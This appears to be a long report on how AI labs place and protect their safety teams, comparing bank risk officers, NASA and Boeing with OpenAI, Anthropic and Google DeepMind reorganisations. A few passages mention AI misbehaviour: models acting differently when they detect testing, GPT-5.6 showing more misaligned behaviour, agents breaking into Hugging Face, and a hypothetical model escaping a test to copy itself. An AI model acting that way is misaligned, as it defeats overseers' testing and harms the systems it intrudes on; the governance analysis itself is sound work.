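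In the spring of 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts what labs trying to build AGI should do. They invited 92 people and got 51 replies, about half of them from the labs themselves. The survey listed 50 practices, including three from the standard equipment of a large company:

| Practice | Answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
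|---|---|---|---|
| An internal audit team, independent of senior management and reporting to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% |
| A board committee to oversee risk management | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% |
| A chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% |

Most of the others answered "I don't know" or took no side. At the time, none of the labs appeared to have any of the three, based on public information. The support is less impressive when compared with support for other practices, since the average practice won 85.2% agreement and third-party model audits won 98%. Internal audit ranked 36th out of 50 by strength of agreement. The respondents were mostly specialists in AI safety and governance whom the researchers already knew of. The proposals were also easy to accept because they were worded briefly and respondents didn't have to say how much delay an audit would be worth.

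*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after about three releases. It suggests auditing tests of a model more often than the rules on who may approve a release, because the tests go out of date quickly and the rules change much less often. It also describes advantages of having a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor can look at secrets that the company would not give a contractor, and the specialists depend less on the company for their careers.

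Two and a half years after the survey, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that checks on AI developers covered how the companies were run. Outside groups tested particular models, and firms held security certificates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but lets them choose who.

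### Banks in the financial crisis

The best data on reporting lines comes from banks, because many had chief risk officers before 2007 and the financial crisis then tested them all at once. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares information from the 2006 filings of 85 large American banks with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when these banks lost an average of 26% of their value.

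At seven of the banks the chief risk officer reported directly to the board, and at six to the chief executive. The other 72 had some other arrangement or no such officer. Aebi and colleagues allowed for differences in size, capital, lending, earlier returns and the makeup of the board, and estimated how the two small groups had done beside the rest:

| Chief risk officer reported to | Banks | Share return over 18 months | Return on equity, 2007–2008 |
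|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 16.6 points lower |

A gap of about 52 percentage points in share returns is very large, and it fits the theory that chief executives who want growth will play down their risk officers' warnings. But it is based on 13 banks, so one or two unusual cases could account for much of it. It is also a correlation, and banks that had the risk officer report to the board may already have had more cautious directors, customers or traditions. Economists sometimes address this problem by finding an outside event that changed only the reporting line, but Aebi and colleagues had no such event.

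Some of their other results are just as useful for AI labs. Putting the chief risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns nearly 5 points higher. On those estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset that difference, and the average committee met about four times. The estimates may not be causal, since some banks may have set up committees because they were already in trouble. Still, they suggest that a committee's name is a poor guide to how much checking it does.

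In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used a broader measure, scoring the risk departments of the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies for strength and independence, based on facts such as the seniority of the chief risk officer. Banks with high scores in 2006 entered the crisis with less exposure to risky mortgage securities and traded less in some kinds of derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years, using data for 2000 to 2008. This controls for lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious tradition. It cannot fully control for changes in leadership, since a new chief executive might strengthen the risk department and cut back on risky lending in the same year.

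The final version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, extended the comparison to 1995–2010. Banks with stronger risk departments in one year had a lower risk of extreme losses in the next, and higher returns on their assets. This is better evidence than the data from the 13 banks because it covers more banks over many more years, but it is still observational. It also measures the strength of the whole department, so it can't isolate the effect of a reporting line.

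All these studies measure losses to banks and their shareholders. An AI accident could mainly harm people who own no shares in the lab, and a reporting line that protects investors might protect those people less.

### NASA's safety offices

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined more than the foam strike, and its *Report Volume I* (2003) includes a history of NASA's attempts to make its safety staff independent.

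NASA had already received this advice. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission told it to create a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and no ties to the programmes. NASA opened the office that July, but its head never got the direct authority. Programmes and centres still funded the safety staff who worked alongside them. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990 and concluded that NASA lacked an "independent and effective safety organization". In 2002 another group of advisers found that no truly independent safety staff had the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. NASA had still not centralised safety funding by Columbia's last flight in 2003.

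The safety office had a senior head and reported directly to the organisation's leadership, but it had no control over money and no power to stop anything. Its place on the organisation chart was close to what the commission had asked for, which may have made the missing powers easier to overlook.

During Columbia's final flight, the engineers assessing the foam strike wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but they had an unclear mandate and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. Those managers had decided before any analysis that the strike was a matter for maintenance after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the lack of connection between engineers and managers the main reason communication was so poor. The safety staff, who were supposed to provide a check, stayed largely silent.

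For comparison, the investigators picked three organisations with good records. Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and managers responsible for cost and schedule do not control technical requirements. SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding, does not let project managers relax a requirement without approval from two separate bodies. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre, checks rockets for the US Air Force without schedule pressure. Launches under its system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

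Those figures are suggestive at best. Military and commercial rockets differ in design, price and customers, and the investigators chose their examples because they had succeeded, so they may have missed organisations with the same structure and a terrible record. Their account of Columbia is stronger evidence because they used documents and interviews to trace how a particular warning failed to get through. It still cannot show how often such failures happen, or whether a better structure would have saved the crew.

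The investigators recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and every exception to them. In Warwick's report for FlightGlobal, investigator Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Until then, most of Boeing's engineers had reported to the managers of their business or aircraft programme, who were also responsible for cost and delivery dates. Shareholders who later sued the directors alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. A Delaware judge, who had to accept the allegations as true at that stage, let the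 case go ahead in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

Boeing changed its reporting lines in the autumn of 2019 so that engineers across the company would report up to its chief engineer instead of to business managers. The board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee, and a new product safety organisation would report to both that committee and senior management. On paper, these changes addressed two of the weaknesses that NASA's investigators had described, because they separated engineers from programme managers and let safety staff report to the directors.

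In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The next month, a group of experts whom Congress had ordered the US aviation regulator to convene reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of employees who approve designs on the regulator's behalf, to protect them from interference. The experts thought this had helped, but warned that managers could still retaliate against these employees through salaries and the rankings used to decide layoffs.

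A before-and-after comparison of one company proves little, especially across a pandemic and a change of chief executive. The panel had come loose because workers had left out its bolts, a manufacturing fault that a new reporting line for engineers might not have prevented. At any company, though, a checker who is given a new reporting line is still exposed to pressure from the old managers if they influence the checker's pay.

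### How far a board can make a team independent

This evidence moderately supports moving a safety team's reporting line from the executives to the board. If directors appoint the team's head, set its budget and receive its reports, the chief executive loses the easiest way to control the team. But no internal team is independent of the board, because every reporting line in a company ends there. The same powers that let directors protect the head of safety also let them dismiss the head, cut the budget or ask for a softer report.

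The board's independence therefore limits the team's. For example, a lab might require a majority of its seven directors, including the chief executive, to approve removing the head of safety. If three of the other directors owe their seats to the chief executive and vote accordingly, the rule gives the head almost no protection. It may even do some harm, because outsiders who see the rule will trust the team's findings more than they should. Altman's 2015 suggestion to keep the lab's leader off the board would have raised this limit a little.

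*The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of the field, cites limited evidence that a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk department is. If so, a weak board is unlikely to build a strong risk department, and some of the department's apparent effect may be due to the board.

A safety team also needs more from its directors than independence from executives. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors, meaning those with no business or family ties to the bank, did no better in the crisis and by some estimates did worse. They suggested that boards had encouraged the risks that later went wrong by pressing for higher shareholder returns before 2007. A director can be independent of the chief executive and still want the same thing. The board's demands seem to matter as well. *Risk governance*, a later study of American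 banks, linked better performance to formal board practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

One objection is that boards can limit their own power over the safety team. They can give the head of safety a fixed term, promise in advance to publish the team's conclusions, or write its budget into a contract. These measures help, because a board that wants to interfere must then break a promise in public. But directors can usually amend rules they wrote themselves. Naval Reactors is more secure because its protections come from law, which the Navy cannot change. A lab can place a nonprofit or a trust above the company's board, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in different ways, but the same questions then apply to the people who run that body. To avoid the problem altogether, a lab needs outside assessors or regulators whom it can't dismiss.

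A safety team can also be less independent than the limit allows. Even an excellent board can have a captive safety team if the chief executive controls the researchers' promotions or the directors never read the team's reports. An unusually stubborn head of safety can be more independent than the structure allows, at least until the board replaces them.

### What separation costs

Many people who work on safety would object that a separate team loses information and influence by being independent. Researchers learn about a problem over lunch or in the middle of an experiment, often long before anyone writes it down. A team that works in another building and has a reputation for causing delays hears about fewer problems, and hears about them later. Schuett expected some staff to see auditors as annoying and bureaucratic, and even to oppose them for fear of what they might find. He also noted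 that some labs already have a divide between product and safety teams. A separate team may also find it harder to recruit good researchers if they think the interesting work is elsewhere.

Safety staff who work beside the builders can change a design while it is still easy to change, whereas an auditor who arrives at the end can only criticize it. A lab that combines its safety and research staff, as OpenAI did in 2026, can expect some of this benefit. But the builders' managers will then also set the safety researchers' goals and judge their performance, which is the control that independence is supposed to remove.

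Naval Reactors suggests how a safety team could have some independence and still know the work closely. The engineers who own the technical requirements, rather than a separate office, are responsible for safety. They know the machinery as well as anyone, and the managers responsible for cost and schedule have no authority over those requirements. An AI lab could do something similar by seating its testers among the researchers and having a board committee set the testers' pay and budget. Internal auditors, working at more of a distance, could check the testers' work. This would cost more than a single team, and the testers would still feel pressure not to disappoint their friends among the researchers.

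Working closely with developers is more valuable for safety testers in an AI lab than for their counterparts in a bank or a shipyard. A bank's risk officer has decades of data on bad loans, while AI testers often have to invent tests for dangers nobody has seen yet, and their best source of ideas is the people who built the model. Testers also need to start before the product is ready, because some of the danger comes earlier, when the lab uses a new model internally or a thief could steal it. Unlike a loan, a model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. To catch this, testers need the training records and access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

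The same differences make protection from managers more important. A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, where outsiders can see that the risk officer was right. When a safety team's evidence is a new kind of test with an ambiguous result, an executive can dismiss it in good faith and may never find out whether that was a mistake. Aebi and colleagues warned that a strong risk officer might reduce a bank's profit in ordinary years, before any crisis shows the benefit. An AI lab could wait much longer to see the benefit of its safety team, which would look like an expense until then.

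## Who runs the safety team and whom they report to

A safety team that looks like an expense needs someone senior to defend it, and labs have tried several ways to arrange this. Some put the team outside the research division, under a head who reports to the chief executive or the board. Others keep it inside research. A founder or senior executive can also run the team alongside another job. These arrangements differ in how much information and status the head of safety has, and in the conflicts of interest they face.

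| Design | Information | Status | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team under the chief executive or board | Hears about problems late, and relies on researchers to share them | Depends on how much the chief executive or board cares | Small in daily work, though a chief executive can still close the team |
| Team inside research | Sees models and training records early | Depends on the head of research | Its managers also have to deliver the models it may want to delay |
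| Founder or executive with the safety post | Can see almost everything, but has little time to look | High, and hard to dismiss | Judges work that he or she directs, and may own a lot of stock |

OpenAI has used all of these designs, sometimes two at once. Its history shows what happened to each design when the people involved fell out or left. But it is weak evidence of how well each design works, because the people, the models and the commercial pressure changed along with the reporting structure.

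### The safety researchers who left to found Anthropic

OpenAI's first safety researchers worked inside its research division. Dario Amodei came from Google in 2016 to lead them. He later became vice president of research and directed the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT.

Their best-known result shows what safety researchers gain from working near the people who build the models. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later used this method to make its language models follow instructions, and it became one of the foundations of ChatGPT. A team working apart from them might have had the same idea, but it would have had a harder time getting anyone to use it. But the method also made the models much easier to sell, so its success is weak evidence of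 how a research division treats a finding that would delay a product.

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei, the vice president of safety and policy, left too, and the seven founders of Anthropic all came from OpenAI. Christiano left a few weeks later to start a research group. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, it wrote that his new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. It also put research, products and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati.

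Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who have their own should go and carry it out. As OpenAI's vice president of research, he had about as much status as a safety-minded employee could get without a board seat, yet he thought he would have more influence by leaving. This is his own account, given after his company had become OpenAI's main rival, but it suggests that a senior research post did not give its holder control over OpenAI's direction.

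### A safety leader on the board

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. Instead of replacing him, OpenAI divided the work among three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The teams were Safety Systems, which worked on releasing current models safely; Preparedness, which assessed the dangers of OpenAI's most advanced models; and Superalignment.

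Superalignment had direct access to the board because Sutskever, one of its two leaders, was a director. He could tell the other directors about a problem without anyone's permission and vote on what to do about it. No later head of safety at OpenAI has had a comparable position.

The arrangement lasted about four months, until Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his board seat. The team had access to the board only because he was a director, so the team lost that access too. If OpenAI had given whoever led the team a right to address the directors, Leike would have kept that right after November 2023.

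Sutskever's position had another weakness, because a director who runs a team has to vote on budgets and disputes that affect it. His colleagues may reasonably wonder whether he is speaking as a director or as the team's head. When such a director votes against the chief executive, the safety team becomes one side in a struggle for control of the company. Sutskever had reasons for his vote well beyond his team's work, but the vote still hurt the team.

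### Two teams outside research

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led this work, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but that Brundage did not say where the rest would go.

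Advisers of this kind have some freedom because they don't have to ship a model. They also have little leverage, because a company can ignore their advice and finish a training run without their approval. If they can't publish their advice either, their influence depends on whether executives want to listen.

OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated purpose of making sure AGI benefits everyone. Altman chose Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher, to lead it and announced that Achiam would report directly to him. That left only Altman between Achiam and the company's board, a shorter reporting line than most heads of safety have.

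The team lasted less than a year and a half. Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded it, moved its seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam told colleagues in July that he was leaving. Seven people employed to promote a mission could not have examined many models, and they had no known power over a release. Reporting directly to the chief executive got them attention while he was interested but did not protect them afterwards, because closing the team did not require a board vote.

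These closures did not necessarily mean that OpenAI was doing less safety work. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that other teams had taken over some of the research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness. About 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That is a serious effort by the standards of the field. But researchers who move to another team take on that team's goals, and the company loses a leader whose main job was to push for the old team's goals.

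### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team was meant to have the broadest view of catastrophic risk. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI assigned the team to test models, forecast new dangers and combine the results in regular reports. The team would also collect proposed safeguards from the other safety teams, run safety drills and help arrange outside audits. Its reports went to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members came from across the company and advised its leaders and the board.

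Since then, the team's leadership has changed about once a year:

| Period | Leader | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He became an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team |
| Spring 2025 to early 2026 | No single head | OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 |
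| Early 2026 to summer 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | Scandinaro ceased to be head of Preparedness |

Candela's internship was his own idea. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to write code again. Mądry's move worried some of his colleagues more, and one former senior employee later said he was then the only person in a safety role with any real power. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change when it happened.

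After Candela, OpenAI spread the team's work across several groups and put the SAG in charge of safety governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, then chaired the SAG, and its leadership was to rotate every year. OpenAI argued that this would balance continuity with fresh views. Annual rotation is reasonable for a committee that reviews other people's work, but less suitable for the person who has to build up tests over several years. OpenAI also made clear in its April 2025 framework that its leaders could approve or reject the SAG's recommendations.

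Frequent changes of leader weaken a safety team even when each change has an innocent explanation. A new head needs months to learn which tests are reliable and which executives keep their word. A head who expects to stay for nine months has less reason to start an argument that would take a year to win. But the evidence that turnover weakened OpenAI's safety team is only circumstantial, and the company kept publishing test results throughout the period.

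### The reorganisation of July 2026

In the second week of July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and taken over the post in 2024 from Lilian Weng, who left to help found another AI company. His teams worked on alignment, the reward rules used in training, and tests for dangerous abilities.

The departure followed a reorganisation that brought safety and research together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, according to Zeff's report in WIRED. Glaese, previously a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

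In his memo, Chen gave speed as the main reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them much closer together, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. He told WIRED separately that safety work should be integrated with the development of the most advanced models and have an earlier, more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches.

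There is a strong case for involving safety staff earlier, since a model is easiest to change before its training starts. Glaese was also a sensible choice if OpenAI wanted one person to do both jobs. She came from alignment research, so the merger did not put safety staff under someone who had only built products.

But Chen's reasons are better arguments for putting the two groups in the same meetings than for giving them the same boss. OpenAI could have required research managers to bring in safety staff before each training run and still had someone outside research set the safety staff's pay. Glaese is now responsible both for delivering research and for reporting findings that might delay it. If a model is late and its tests are unfinished, she must decide how to weigh the two responsibilities, probably before anyone senior to her hears about the problem.

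A merger doesn't create more time for testing, either. If releases come twice as often and each needs the same tests, the safety staff have twice as much work however well they coordinate. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn and complained about the same speed that Chen had described. He argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, and he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, moving the safety team to another part of the company would not have helped much while the schedule stayed the same.

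Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. Stan described Glaese's position as newly created, but Weng had held almost the same title for a few months in 2024.

The change also came at a bad time, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that week and its own tests had found more worrying misaligned behaviour in the model than in earlier ones. Agarwal left in July as well, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). But OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy within about a month, and a source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. The number of departures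 is therefore weak evidence of a purge of safety staff, though it is better evidence that OpenAI was losing the people who knew most about its safety procedures just as it rearranged them.

### The dispute over Preparedness

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that CTech, an Israeli technology site, put at up to $1 trillion. Its AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and a large part of the Preparedness team's job was to assess what models might do in such a case.

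OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself. They all reported to Jain, whom the company now called "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its earlier story and added that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness. Engadget understood this to be the only change to the team.

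The two accounts disagree mostly about whether specialists who share a manager, but have no head of their own, are still a team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that nobody disputed that the work had been divided among senior staff by subject, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

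The Financial Times was right that something important had changed, though OpenAI's version has the advantage of naming the subjects and the person in charge. The 2023 framework gave one team the job of combining evidence about different dangers, which matters because dangers can combine. A model might be slightly too weak at hacking to alarm the cybersecurity lead and slightly too weak at AI research to alarm the self-improvement lead, yet still be able to break out of a test and make a better copy of itself. Jain is now the obvious person to notice this, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. The SAG could notice it too, if the leads' reports reach it in enough detail.

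Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning at the same time to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. The company would bring in alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and use more compute to understand how its systems reason and act. These are improvements if OpenAI carries them out, but the company was revising its rules on catastrophic risk just after the post of leading that work had fallen vacant.

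### Counting the steps to the board

The reorganisation probably moved the head of safety further from the board, but the public evidence for each link varies in quality.

| Link in the chain after July 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Jain reports to Glaese | Chen's memo, which WIRED saw |
| Glaese reports to Chen | A newsletter says so, and Chen's memo fits |
| Chen reports to Altman | Altman announced this in September 2024 |
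| Altman answers to OpenAI Group's board | The board hires and dismisses the chief executive |
| OpenAI Group's board answers to the OpenAI Foundation's board | The Foundation appoints the company's directors |

Jain is four steps below the company's board and five below the Foundation's. The last step adds less separation than it appears to, because Bret Taylor chairs both boards and most directors of one also sit on the other. The newsletter is *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. The link between Glaese and Chen is the weakest in the table.

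The steps in the old arrangement are harder to count because WIRED did not name Heidecke's manager. If he reported to Altman, he was two steps from the company's board, and the reorganisation added two more. It added one if he reported to Chen and none if he reported to another vice president under Chen. Chen announced the change and thanked Heidecke on the company's behalf, which suggests that Heidecke already worked in Chen's organisation. One extra step is therefore most likely, but this is a guess.

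Suppose that each manager between the head of safety and the directors has a 90% chance of passing on a serious warning at full strength. With two managers, the warning reaches the directors at full strength 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and with three, 73% of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that managers act independently, when in practice they all face pressure from the same launch date. An extra manager can also help, because researchers may listen to a vice president they respect when they would have ignored the same warning from an interim head.

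Staff can reach the directors by other routes, including the Safety and Security Committee. But when OpenAI made that committee independent of Altman in September 2024, it wrote that the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests. If the same managers give that briefing, they could still edit what the directors hear.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk by making sure the policy is well designed and the company follows it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic kept the position when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

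Kaplan is about as well informed as a safety officer could be. He helped discover the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and compute, and he understands what a new training run is likely to produce. He is also one of the company's founders, which gives him standing that the heads of Preparedness lacked and makes him harder for an executive to push aside.

But he also helps direct the science that his safety decisions could hold back, and as a founder he owns a valuable stake in the company. The post is only one of his duties, so staff who work for him or for other executives have to do much of the checking.

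Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required its Responsible Scaling Officer to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and the company promised a way to take complaints about the officer to a director. That last rule is valuable because the officer may be the one at fault. But it only works if staff know enough to complain and believe a director would side with them against an officer who is also a founder.

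Anthropic's officer has much more status than OpenAI's heads of safety, but also a bigger conflict of interest. Anthropic's design looks better for disputes with the sales department. A well-protected outsider to research would be better for disputes about whether the researchers have fooled themselves, but neither company has such a person in the post.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from more powerful systems. Safety researchers work in the research organisation and bring their findings to these councils.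 Google's 2025 safety framework lists both councils among the bodies that can review the company's plans when a model nears a dangerous level of ability.

A council can keep meeting when a member leaves, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness work, led by a single official, went without a head for most of a year after he changed jobs. Putting an operations chief and a scientist in charge of different councils also brings in more than one kind of knowledge. Legg has thought about the dangers of AGI since before he helped found DeepMind in 2010, and like Kaplan he has a founder's standing.

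Committees also have well-known weaknesses. Their members have other jobs and depend on papers that staff prepare. Google does not publish the councils' minutes or votes, so outsiders can't tell how often the councils have sent a project back.

The councils are also far from any board. Google DeepMind has no governing board of its own with power over Google. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and sits on Alphabet's board. A council chair who works for Hassabis is three steps from Alphabet's directors, nominally closer than Jain is to OpenAI's. But Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising, YouTube and much else, and they owe their duties to Alphabet and its shareholders. A warning about one AI model would have to compete for their time in a way it would not at OpenAI.

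### Keeping the leader off the board

Altman suggested in 2015 that the person running the lab should probably stay off the board. He returned to OpenAI's board in March 2024, but no head of safety has been a director since Sutskever lost his seat. In effect, the restriction now applies to the heads of safety, who have less power than Altman, and not to him. Altman can explain a safety finding to the other directors as their colleague, while the person who made the finding has to rely on him to explain it well.

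Sutskever's case also gives some support to keeping safety leaders off the board. His seat did not protect his team for long, and it tied the team's future to a fight over the chief executive. But this is one case from an unusually bitter dispute, and it could just as easily show that one safety-minded insider on a small board is too few. Amodei's experience supports the opposite view. He ran research at OpenAI without a board seat, concluded that he could not set the company's course, and left, partly to do safety his own way. He is both chief executive and a director of the company he then founded, so he did not adopt the 2015 rule either.

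Directors need a colleague who understands the models, but that colleague doesn't have to be someone who runs a team. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgment would strengthen the board's oversight. Christiano has no product to ship or team budget to defend at OpenAI, and he knows enough to ask what a test left out. As a former employee, he may be more sympathetic to the researchers than an outsider would be, but that is a smaller conflict than Sutskever had.

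A director like Christiano still needs information from inside the lab. The arrangement that best fits these cases would keep the chief executive and the head of safety off the board, put independent experts on it, and give the head of safety a standing right to speak to those experts without a manager present. None of the three labs is known to have all of this. OpenAI has an expert on its board but lacks the rest of the 2015 rule. At least on the organisation chart, Glaese, Chen and Altman are between Jain and that expert.

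## Who can stop a model

At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. Safety staff test the model and advise him, and a committee of the Foundation's board can overrule the decision. OpenAI set out this procedure in its Preparedness Framework, which it last revised in April 2025. OpenAI had not published its planned rewrite of the framework by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the company's restructuring.

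### From test results to a decision

Suppose that OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Before release, the model would go through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Evidence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Research leads and testers under Saachi Jain | Automated tests and slower examinations by experts | Can raise an alarm |
| Reporting | Safety staff | A Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections | Can advise |
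| Review | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Both reports | Judges the danger, then recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards |
| Decision | Altman or his designate | The SAG's recommendation | Can release the model or hold it back |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Briefings, and any reports it asks for | Can delay or stop the release |

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. The levels apply to biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't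 plan to release it.

Much depends on how reviewers interpret "sufficiently", which has no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, approved of the general approach to preventing misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and warned that a model might help human hackers enormously before it could automate their work. Two honest reviewers could therefore read the same reports on the hacking model and disagree about whether OpenAI should release it.

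The SAG's job is to settle such disagreements. It determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leaders can "approve or reject" its recommendations. They also appoint the group's members, who hold senior jobs in the company. In the three lines model, the SAG belongs to the second line, because it can challenge the builders but works for the same management. Its advice still has some force, because a chief executive who rejects it leaves a record that the directors can ask to see.

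The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had much the same chain of command but a different standard. Leaders made the decision and the board could reverse it. OpenAI scored each model from low to critical on a four-level scale, after allowing for its safeguards, and promised not to release one that scored above medium. In 2025 it replaced the scorecard with the two reports and cut the levels to two. The decision now depends more openly on a judgment about the safeguards.

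OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. It now addresses that danger by limiting political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating influence operations. These measures may work well against customers who misuse a model, but a finding that a model was dangerously persuasive would no longer trigger the procedure in the table.

### Reviews that people skipped or rushed

People with a veto can use it only if someone brings them the model. OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, jointly ran an earlier review body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to examine models before release. The DSB had trouble getting models submitted to it.

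In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test, but in June 2024 it confirmed the story to The New York Times and said the DSB had given its approval afterwards. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified at the Musk trial that the model was not a huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

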